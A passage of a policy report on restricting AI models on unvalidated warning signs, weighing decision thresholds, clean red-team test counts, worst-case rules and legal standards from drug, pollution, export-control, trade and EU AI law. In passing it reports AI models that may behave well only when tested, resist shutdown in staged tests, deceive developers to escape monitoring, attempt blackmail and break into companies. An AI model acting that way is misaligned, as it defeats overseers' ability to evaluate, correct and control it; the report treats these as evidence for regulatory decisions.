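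Anterola and colleagues compared this with a limit of $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. To get below the limit, a developer would have to reduce the exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. Staged access that prevented 60% of the harm would still leave about $27 billion, far above the limit. However, it would also prevent about $41 billion of harm, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that. Comparing the remaining harm with a fixed limit can show that a restriction is too weak, but not whether it is worth its cost.

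The dollar figures are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, and they don't count the benefits to defenders who use the same model. About $50 billion of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, against which AI may help defenders a great deal. Anterola and colleagues calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all of these attacks. This partly answers the objection that they leave out the benefits to defenders, but the $18 billion depends on the same illustrative inputs.

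### What a validation study is worth

Suppose the government in the invented example thinks that probabilities of 1% and 9.2% are equally credible. Their average is 5.1%, so the government chooses staged access, which has an average loss of about 10.2. It could also pay researchers to find out which probability is right while staged access stays in place.

If the answer is 1%, the government keeps staged access and the study changes nothing. If the answer is 9.2%, the government switches to suspension and reduces its average loss from 16.7 units to 13.7. The study has a 50% chance of saving about 3 units, so it is worth about 1.5 units. If each unit is $10 million, the government should be willing to pay up to $15 million for the study.

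That figure assumes the study always gives the right answer. If it is right 80% of the time, a result of 9.2% means the average probability is about 7.6%, which is still high enough for suspension, but the study is worth only about 0.5 units. If it is right less than about 69% of the time, it is worth nothing, because neither result would move the average above 6.7% and the government would keep staged access whatever the researchers found. The study is also worth less if much of the harm would happen before it ended.

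A study has no value for a decision it can't change. If the government were unsure whether the probability was 1% or 3.9%, for example, it would choose staged access either way. The same is usually true of an exercise test when a patient very probably has heart disease. An abnormal result might raise the probability to 98% and a normal one might lower it to 76%, but the doctor would usually treat the patient in both cases.

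Pauker and Kassirer therefore proposed two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the higher one, and tests only between them, where testing is worthwhile. This approach is reasonable for an AI model too, except that a government can usually impose a light restriction while it tests. Some laws also require officials to keep looking for evidence while a provisional restriction lasts.

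A validation study may also be useful for many later models. If the same precursor appears in ten later models and the choice is similar each time, the study could be worth about 15 units instead of 1.5. A single developer would receive only part of that value, which is a good reason for governments or several developers to share the cost.

### How the standard of proof moves with the stakes

Drug regulators have used a single statistical standard for very different decisions. The FDA commonly accepts a trial result if an ineffective drug would produce it by chance at most 2.5% of the time. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated, for each of 25 deadly diseases, the limit that would do patients the least harm.

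They measured harm on a scale where 0 means no loss of health and 1 means death. They estimated from national health statistics that approving an ineffective drug would cause each patient 0.07 of harm through side effects. The harm from rejecting an effective drug depended on how much death and disability the disease caused despite existing treatments. It was 0.71 per patient for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted harm to people in the trial and to patients waiting for the result, and assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working.

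The best limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer. It was looser than the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

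These percentages are the chance that an ineffective drug passes the trial, not thresholds for approving a drug. Those thresholds can be calculated from the harm per patient of each kind of error. Approving a drug for pancreatic cancer does more good than harm if the chance that it works exceeds 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 58%. A drug with a 50% chance of working starts far above the threshold for pancreatic cancer, so the trial only has to screen out drugs that look clearly ineffective. For prostate cancer, the same drug starts below the threshold and needs evidence in its favour.

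For drugs, the weaker standard favours permission, while for AI models it would favour restriction. In both cases, people should accept weaker evidence for acting when failing to act would be worse. The analysis therefore does not generally support either strict or lenient regulators.

How much evidence a decision-maker needs also depends on the starting probability. If a drug for pancreatic cancer had a 60% chance of working before the trial instead of 50%, Montazerhodjat and Lo's best limit would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The harm from each of the two mistakes would not change, so the action threshold would still be 9%. Two officials who agree on the harms of restricting an AI model can likewise disagree about a test result because one started with a probability of 1% and the other with 10%.

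The FDA's draft guidance on using starting probabilities in drug trials treats them as information from before the study. *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026) supports this approach, though some people object that starting probabilities are just personal opinions. The approach works best when there are earlier trials to draw on, and for a new kind of AI model there may be little except opinion.

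The harm from each mistake is also harder to estimate for AI, because the catastrophes haven't happened and there are no national statistics on them. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could propose how harmful each mistake is, while FDA officials continued to make the decisions. A government could ask a similar board to estimate *c*, *e* and *H* for an AI restriction. Ideally, the board would do this before anyone sees the test results, because people who already want a restriction can easily find numbers that justify it.

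One can also work backwards from a decision to the harms that would justify it. Montazerhodjat and Lo did this for a standard trial with the 2.5% limit and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug. They found that such a trial would be ideal for a mild disease with only about 17,500 patients. In the AI example, a government that chose suspension over staged access at a probability of 1% would be acting as if the harm were at least 2,667, almost seven times the stated 400. Someone should then ask whether the stated figure is too low or the restriction too severe.

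### How many clean tests a developer needs

A developer whose model is above the threshold may hope to lower its probability by running more tests and finding nothing wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record can lower it.

Suppose a dangerous model would fail 1% of tests. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 459 tests. It is tempting to conclude that 459 clean tests make the model about 100 times less likely to be dangerous. Kaur's figure is 915, because a model with an acceptable level of risk may also fail sometimes. Kaur assumes that it fails half as often, on 0.5% of tests. The likelihood ratio after *n* clean tests is then

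(0.99 / 0.995)ⁿ

The 459 tests are enough only if acceptable models never fail. Here they sometimes do, so each clean test provides only about half as much evidence that the model is acceptable, and the developer needs about twice as many tests.

Kaur links the number of tests to how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as not, the developer should release it only after the odds of danger have fallen by a factor of 100. This is where the 915 tests come from. If the dangerous model fails only 0.1% of tests, the developer needs 9,204 tests, and at 0.01%, 92,097. By comparison, the largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions.

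The same method works for the invented example. To justify leaving the model alone, the developer must bring the probability of danger below 0.8%, the threshold for staged access. If a dangerous model would fail 1% of tests, the number of clean tests needed is roughly:

| Probability before the tests | Acceptable model fails 0.5% of tests | Acceptable model never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 20 |
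| 3.9% | 310 | 160 |
| 9.2% | 490 | 250 |

These numbers of tests are manageable. But a developer starting at 9.2% would need about 50,000 clean tests if a dangerous model would fail only one test in 10,000 and an acceptable model half as often. Clean tests are therefore good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Many test collections contain groups of similar questions, and a model that passes one question in a group will probably pass the others. With groups of 10 and a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 1.9 times as many questions, which would raise 490 to more than 900. With groups of 25, it needs 3.4 times as many.

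Skilled attackers can produce much stronger evidence than a fixed list of questions. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, so two independent failures would bring the example model from 9.2% to below the threshold. If the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, seven independent failures would be needed. A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough to make the attackers' failure reassuring.

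The developer can estimate that success rate by trying the attack on a model it already knows to be dangerous. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never report the results. Even these results may be misleading if the new model can tell when it is being tested. If dangerous models always behaved well during tests, no number of clean results would change the probability that the new model is dangerous.

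A developer doesn't always need a perfect record. A model that fails 1% of tests should fail about five times in 520, while one that fails 0.5% should fail two or three times. A single failure in 520 tests therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.5% rate by about seven. A rule that restricted any model after one failure would count this favourable evidence against the model. But if testers are asking whether the model can do something dangerous at all, one reproducible success may settle the question, however many other tests are clean.

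### When nobody can state the probability

Decision-makers often have no single probability they would be willing to defend, but they may be able to give a range. In the invented example, staged access is the best option at any probability between 0.8% and 6.7%, so an official who is confident that the probability is between 1% and 6% doesn't need to be more precise.

Even very wide disagreements about the probability may not affect the choice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) runs its calculations with a 75% and a 25% probability of an AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the first figure for a period of rapid AI progress, and another group gave the second for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. These are different events, but both probabilities are far above 6.7%, so someone who applied either to the example would suspend the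 model. In the paper, switching between them changes the estimated level of risk but not whether it is cheaper to take computing power for safety work from customers or from other research.

If the range crosses a threshold, the official needs another rule. The most cautious well-known rule is maximin, the name for Gardiner's rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. To see how it works, add a permanent ban that costs 49 and prevents all the harm:

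| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | 400 | 351 |
| Staged access | 2 | 162 | 113 |
| Suspend | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Ban | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Under maximin, the official should choose the ban, because its worst outcome is a loss of 49 units and the worst outcome of suspension is a loss of 50. Compared with suspension, the ban loses 39 more units if the model is safe and 1 fewer if it is dangerous. The ban would still be the right choice under maximin if the chance of danger were one in a million.

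The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in 1975. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago, which they would have to fly to, and the plane might crash. Someone who followed maximin would stay in New York. Harsanyi thought it irrational to make a decision depend completely on a very unlikely outcome. Defenders of maximin can reply that passengers know from safety records that flying is safe, whereas nobody has similar records for advanced AI. That is a good reply when nobody knows anything about the probability of disaster, but it is much weaker when there is evidence that the probability is low, even if the evidence doesn't support an exact figure.

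Minimax regret is a less extreme rule. It selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice the official could have made with full knowledge. In the table, that option is suspension rather than a ban. But this rule also ignores probability. If the official learned that the chance of danger was only 1%, the rule would still select suspension, which would lose 10.4 on average, compared with 3.6 for staged access.

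Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, use minimax regret to calculate the most another study could cost and still be worthwhile, without assuming a starting probability. They applied this method to 42 evaluations of cash payments to poor households, assuming a $10 million programme for each. The median maximum cost was about $3,500, but the average was $310,000. Only three of the programmes justified another study costing $500,000. A funder with a limited budget should therefore look for the few decisions in which more evidence would help most.

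This method would be difficult to apply to AI precursors. It requires an unbiased estimate of a policy's effect, with a known margin of error, and nobody has one for a restriction that has never been tried. It also leaves out the benefits people lose while they wait for the study, which may be large when a widely used model is unavailable.

Another approach is to prepare for the worst case that the evidence hasn't excluded. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and to delay AI progress by no more than a year. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan requires the promises to hold for every rate of risk reduction the regulator can't rule out.

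In Gan's main scenario, a regulator could not keep both promises under any policy if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the central estimate. A regulator that couldn't rule out productivity that low would have to give up one of them. Gan also considers a policy that devotes all computing power to safety research first and resumes development later. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% with development at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator knew the central estimate was right, a shorter delay would be enough and customers would lose only 4.1%.

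These percentages are poor forecasts because their inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, but they show why worst-case reasoning still needs evidence. Someone has to decide which cases are both bad enough to worry about and too plausible to exclude, and evidence that narrows that range can make protection much less burdensome.

Decision-makers can also combine probabilities with worst-case reasoning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that doesn't know how a developer will learn about a technology's dangers. They find that the regulator gets the best guarantee by limiting how far the developer can go and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The regulator modeled in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly uses ordinary probabilities for what it expects to learn itself and assumes the worst only about what the developer might learn.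 The paper acknowledges some tension in treating the two differently. Still, using probabilities where there is evidence for them and worst-case reasoning elsewhere seems sensible.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The action threshold approaches zero as the harm grows. If the harm in the example were 400 million instead of 400, suspending the model would be better than leaving it alone at any probability above about one in 36 million. Almost nobody could show that the probability was lower than that. Someone who wanted to restrict a model could therefore always justify it by imagining a large enough disaster.

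Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In a story by Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger offers a larger reward. If Pascal cares only about expected value, a large enough reward will always persuade him to hand over the wallet, unless his trust in the mugger's promise falls as quickly as the promised reward grows.

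One proposed solution is to ignore probabilities below some limit. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. However, whether a risk falls below the limit then depends on how people divide it up. If each of 1,000 models has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a government using Buffon's limit would ignore every one of them, although together they have about a 1% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. A government could avoid this by applying the limit to a whole policy over many years instead of to each model.

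Another option is to limit how much any harm counts. If the limit were 40,000 units, the threshold for suspending the model rather than leaving it alone could never fall below about 0.03%. But above the limit, more deaths would make no difference to the decision, which is hard to defend. The disagreement is partly about future generations. The loss of everyone now alive would be enormous but finite, and the most extreme figures usually come from counting people who might live later.

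Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that almost any rule must sometimes recommend either giving up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one, or passing up an enormous benefit to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only exceptions are rules under which A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

A more practical response is to ask for evidence that a restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe. Someone can also imagine the restriction causing a catastrophe, for example by delaying a vaccine before a pandemic or leaving the most advanced models to a more reckless developer. Without evidence for either possibility, imagining a larger harm strengthens both equally. The case for restriction then depends on evidence that it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and an unvalidated precursor may provide very little.

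None of this justifies dismissing the whole subject of AI catastrophe as Pascal's mugging, because many people who worry about it think the probability is at least several per cent, and some put it much higher. They may be wrong, but at those probabilities a restriction can be worthwhile without an astronomical estimate of the harm. In the invented example, someone who believes the probability is 10% should suspend the model even though the harm is only 40 times the cost of suspending it.

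## Legal tests for restricting on uncertain evidence

A government that thinks a restriction would do more good than harm still needs the legal power to impose it. Laws on pollution, food and medicines have long let officials act before they are certain, and courts have had to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. Most of these laws don't cover AI, but the rulings show which justifications tend to survive a legal challenge.

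| Regime | Who bears the burden | Standard | How long the measure lasts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US leaded petrol rules | Agency | "Significant risk of harm" | Until changed | Courts, for arbitrary decisions |
| US workplace health rules | Agency | Significant risk, supported by substantial evidence | Until changed; about six months for emergency rules | Courts |
| US export controls | Government decides, but rarely has to prove its case in court | "Unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use | No fixed limit | Courts, only for extreme errors or constitutional claims |
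| EU precautionary measures | EU institution | Risk backed by available scientific data | Until review of new evidence | EU courts, for manifest errors |
| Trade law on food and farm products | Disputed | Too little evidence for a full risk assessment | A "reasonable period" before review | World Trade Organization panels |
| US accelerated drug approval | Drug company | Surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict benefit | Until later trials confirm or refute the benefit | The drug regulator, then courts |
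| EU AI Act | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" for ordering safeguards | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| California and New York AI laws | Developer must disclose | No test for restricting a model | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Leaded petrol and benzene

By the 1970s it was well established that lead was poisonous at high doses and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. It was much harder to show that the lead in the air was making people ill, because people also took in lead from food and old paint, researchers couldn't find a comparison group that had breathed none, and they couldn't ethically expose volunteers to harmful doses. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control any fuel additive that "will endanger" public health. The agency concluded that lead posed a significant risk, especially to city children,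 and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their fuel over five years.

Manufacturers replied that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments by five votes to four. It reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without ever reaching it, and held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small risk of a great harm may be enough. The action threshold uses the same reasoning, although the court didn't put numbers on it. The agency could rely on "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

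The D.C. Circuit also rejected the manufacturers' argument that the agency should consider lead from petrol in isolation. It gave the example that 30 units of lead in the blood from air might be harmless alone, and so might 30 from food, but 60 would be a definite threat. Someone who argues that an AI model adds little marginal risk could face a similar reply if several small additions together make an attack feasible. But before banning an additive completely, the law required the agency to find that the likely replacement would be less dangerous. A similar rule for AI would require officials to consider which model people would use instead.

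Another part of the Clean Air Act did require proof that a pollutant causes harm. Listing a pollutant under that part led to compulsory national standards, whatever they cost. The court thought it reasonable for Congress to demand firmer proof before imposing such disruptive standards. The same reasoning supports requiring better evidence to withdraw an AI model than to make its developer monitor it.

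An unvalidated precursor could pass the *Ethyl* test if an agency explained why it expected harm and had some evidence for each step of its reasoning. But the EPA was regulating lead, a known poison, and the doubt was mainly about how much harm it did at ordinary doses. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. A finding that a model can break into real companies is therefore much closer to the lead case than a finding that it sometimes resists shutdown in a staged test.

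The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without finding that 10 parts per million was dangerous. It assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and set the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet.

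Five of the nine justices voted against the rule, though for different reasons. Four of them agreed that OSHA first had to find a significant risk and could not shift that burden to industry. Three of those four added that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". This standard applies to whether a significant risk exists, not to whether a worker will become ill. According to the opinion, a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, so an agency could meet the standard by showing that the chance was probably at least that high.

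OSHA might have won if it had been willing to defend an estimate of the risk. An industry witness had testified that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death per 2,000 workers, which is close to the opinion's example. But OSHA refused to rely on this estimate and insisted that it couldn't quantify the benefit precisely. In 1987, after workers had spent nearly a decade under the old limit, OSHA issued the stricter limit again with estimates of the deaths it would prevent, and that rule survived.

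The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the EPA had found a significant risk and OSHA hadn't. A rule that treated every model with a precursor as dangerous until its developer proved otherwise would have the same weakness as the benzene rule, unless Congress had placed the burden on developers. Congress has shifted the burden in this way for some toxic substances. An agency that estimated the likelihood ratio and defended the estimate would be in a much better position. Under the benzene opinion, officials don't need scientific certainty and can make cautious assumptions that have the support of "a body of reputable scientific thought".

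American workplace law also lets OSHA impose an emergency rule at once if workers face "grave danger", but OSHA must replace it with an ordinary rule within six months. OSHA issued an emergency rule for benzene in 1977, but an appeals court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect. A similar deadline would suit an AI restriction based on a new test result, because officials would have to produce better evidence or let the restriction lapse.

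### Export controls and the limits of review

Judges examined the lead and benzene rules fairly thoroughly. Even the deferential test in *Ethyl*, which presumes that an agency's decision is valid, required the court to make a "searching and careful" inquiry into the facts. The American order against Claude Fable 5 was legally very different because the Commerce Department issued it under export-control law. The U.S. Code exempts almost everything the department does under that law from the usual requirements of public notice, hearings and judicial review.

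The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little judicial review is left. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji, a Chinese company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. The department had concluded that Changji used forced labour. Changji denied this and sued, arguing that the law didn't allow the department to list companies over human rights.

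Because ordinary review was unavailable, the company could only argue that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. To win, a challenger must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" limit in a statute, and that the error was "so extreme that one may view it as jurisdictional or nearly so". Ordinary mistakes of law or fact aren't enough, and judges defer even more when national security is involved. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. It repeated an earlier description of this kind of claim as a "Hail Mary pass" (a desperate long throw in American football), a phrase the Supreme Court also used in 2025.

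Under the department's own regulation, the standard of proof for the Entity List is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Changji argued that the department hadn't met this standard, but the judges doubted that a company could use an *ultra vires* claim to enforce an agency's own regulation. If restricted companies can't enforce the standard in court, it gives them very little protection.

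The Fable order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, and not an Entity List decision. Just Security, a law and policy website, says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors bound for China. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), using export law to control who may use an AI model was unprecedented.

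Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two weaknesses in the order. First, the order cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, but it applied to foreign nationals everywhere and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. Second, the department can treat giving technology to foreigners inside the United States as an export only if the company "releases" the technology to them, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on enough of those answers. According to the essay, this reply would probably fail because the department has previously said that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release.

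These arguments would be strong under ordinary review, but under *Changji* a challenger must show that the department's reading was obviously wrong, and a novel reading of a vague word may not be. The mismatch over countries looks like a plainer error, but that limit is in a regulation, and the court had doubts about enforcing regulations this way. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June 2026. Challengers could also bring constitutional claims, such as free speech or due process, because the exemption doesn't remove them.

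None of these arguments depends on whether the precursor predicts harm, and in an export-control case a court would probably never consider that question. Officials may have secret evidence, and publicly explaining a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers. These concerns justify a closed hearing better than they justify having almost no review. The problem also predates the Fable order. Moloney (2025) defends the department's authority over national security but finds that Entity List decisions often lack transparency and involve long delays.

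### Precaution and proportionality in Europe

A case in European law closely resembles restricting a model on an unvalidated precursor. Farmers used to add virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in the animals and worried that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, making related human medicines less effective. Nobody had conclusively shown that the resistance spread this way. The European Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern, but the Council of the European Union banned it in December 1998.

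In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the Council's ban on an antibiotic. It accepted that officials can act before anyone has fully demonstrated a risk, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The available scientific data must adequately support the concern, and officials must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. They may reject their experts' advice if they give scientific reasons of comparable quality. The court reviewed the decision only for manifest error and did not itself decide whether the antibiotic was dangerous.

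A precursor can therefore justify even a ban under *Pfizer*, provided there is evidence for the path from precursor to harm. The Council had laboratory and animal studies suggesting that resistance could spread, as well as experience with similar antibiotics. For AI, uplift trials and real break-ins could provide such evidence. A study that reports "scheming" without a control condition would be much easier to challenge, since an ordinary explanation might fit the result just as well.

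Pfizer's case also shows how slow judicial review can be. The judgment came almost four years after the ban, and the court had refused to suspend it in the meantime. An AI model might be obsolete by the time its developer won a case like this, so the right to challenge a restriction is more useful if a judge can quickly suspend the restriction.

European measures must also be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains the three parts of this test. A measure must be *suitable*, meaning reasonably effective at achieving a legitimate aim. It must be *necessary*, meaning that no less restrictive measure would be equally effective. It must be *balanced*, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit.

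The proportionality requirements rule out the worst decisions and leave officials to choose among the rest. In the earlier invented example, staged access was a better choice than suspension for a model with a 3.9% chance of causing harm. The necessity test still wouldn't rule out suspension, because staged access prevents less of the harm. The balancing test probably wouldn't either, because suspension causes a loss of 10 units and prevents an average loss of about 14. Suspension could therefore be lawful even though it was the worse choice.

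Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work for the European Commission's AI Office, apply the test to the evaluations that regulators require, not to restrictions. To be suitable, an evaluation should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. They recommend starting with cheap evaluations and requiring more burdensome ones only if the results are worrying or unclear.

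The paper's example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests it compares, directs the model to the flawed code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of risk. A worrying result would lead to further testing with BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts, or CyberGym, which covers far more flaws and probably costs the most to run. A regulator following this approach would use HonestCyberEval to clear models that fail it, but would not restrict a model just for succeeding. The paper leaves open how to weigh the information from a test against its burden, and calls this partly a normative judgement.

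### Provisional measures in trade law and medicine

Precaution is easier to accept when whoever acts on weak evidence must also look for better evidence. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has such a rule. A country that restricts imports on these grounds normally needs a scientific risk assessment. Under Article 5.7, it may act provisionally "where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", on the basis of "available pertinent information". It must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

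Japan lost a WTO case in 1999 for neglecting these duties. It had required exporters to prove separately for each variety of apple and several other crops that their treatment against the codling moth, an insect pest, worked. The Appellate Body found that Japan hadn't looked for evidence that varieties differed or reviewed the rule in time. Japan lost again in 2003 over fire blight, a disease of apple trees, because scientists had already studied it extensively. The Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence, which allows provisional measures, from remaining uncertainty, which alone doesn't. The burden of proof under Article 5.7 is less settled. The panel in the fire blight case placed it on Japan, while the panel in a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops placed it on the complaining countries.

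The agreement doesn't cover AI, but an unvalidated precursor would fit Article 5.7 fairly well, because there is too little evidence for a full risk assessment and a test result is pertinent information. The restriction would become unlawful if the government did nothing to find out whether the precursor predicted harm. Article 5.7 requires governments to seek information even when it is unlikely to change their decision. This could waste some money, but it stops them from simply asserting that more evidence wouldn't help.

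*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It bases this duty on the human right to life together with precaution, which it considers a general principle of international law. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution had that status. Even if it does, a duty to reduce the risk wouldn't determine which models a government should restrict or on what evidence.

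American drug law has a similar provisional arrangement, but uses it to permit products. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA distinguishes these surrogates from validated ones, which can support ordinary approval. The company must usually run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if those trials fail.

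Confirmation can take a long time. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on the basis of a surrogate. Results from a larger trial in 2019 showed that the drug didn't work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. Its manufacturer had little reason to hurry, since it could sell the drug while its benefit was unconfirmed. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval and sped up the process for withdrawing a drug.

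A government that has restricted an AI model may have just as little reason to finish a validation study quickly, because the study could show that the restriction was a mistake. The FDA's experience suggests that the government should have to start the study before the restriction begins or soon after. Having the restriction lapse after a deadline would give the government more reason to finish, but it would also give the developer a reason to delay if the study depended on its cooperation. The government could avoid this by extending the deadline to make up for any delay the developer caused.

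"Reasonably likely to predict" would be a sensible standard for temporarily restricting an AI model if it varied with the stakes. A drug company must have some biological or clinical reason to think a surrogate predicts benefit, and a regulator could similarly ask for a plausible mechanism and results from control conditions. But the action threshold falls as the possible harm grows, so the AI standard would have to require less evidence when the possible harm is greater, as the court's standard did in *Ethyl*.

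### Restriction powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission act against a general-purpose AI model in stages, each with its own condition. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The panel must give its reasons. Under Article 92, the AI Office can then evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

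Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requirements are formally "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has only been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, so courts have had little time to interpret them.

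An unvalidated precursor should usually be enough for an alert, and often for an evaluation. Whether it could justify compulsory safeguards depends on what "substantiated" means. Many precursors would qualify if independent experts only have to confirm the test result, but far fewer would if the evidence must also connect that result to harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. *Pfizer* suggests that EU courts would require some scientific support for the connection, but not proof.

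Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for safeguards, but a restriction or withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission would need less specific evidence to withdraw a model than to require a safeguard. A court would probably avoid this result by applying proportionality, because a withdrawal without even a substantiated concern would be hard to defend as necessary or balanced.

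The developer normally has a right to be heard before the measure takes effect, and can challenge it in the EU courts. Article 93 sets no end date for a restriction and doesn't require the Commission to keep looking for evidence, whereas Article 5.7 would. These powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they would probably be of little use against models that a developer uses only internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

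### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the state no power to block a model because of a test result. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

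SB 53 treats some precursors as incidents that a developer must report, such as a model deceiving the developer to escape its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty doesn't apply when the deception happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A staged blackmail experiment would therefore not count as an incident, while similar deception during ordinary internal work might. The distinction makes sense because behaviour that nobody set out to produce is better evidence of how a model behaves in use. It also means that the state may learn about a worrying test result only through the developer's risk summaries.

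New York's legislature initially went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Precursor evidence could have mattered a great deal under that rule, although a court would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the prohibition with disclosure rules close to California's. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect in January 2027.

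A precursor can still lead to a legally required restriction in California, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. If the developer commits in its framework to withhold any model that reaches a certain score, it must do so whether or not anyone has validated the score. But developers write their own frameworks, and one that makes a firm commitment takes on a legal risk that competitors can avoid by saying only that they "may consider" a pause, which commits them to almost nothing.

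## Restrictions imposed on AI models, 2019 to 2026

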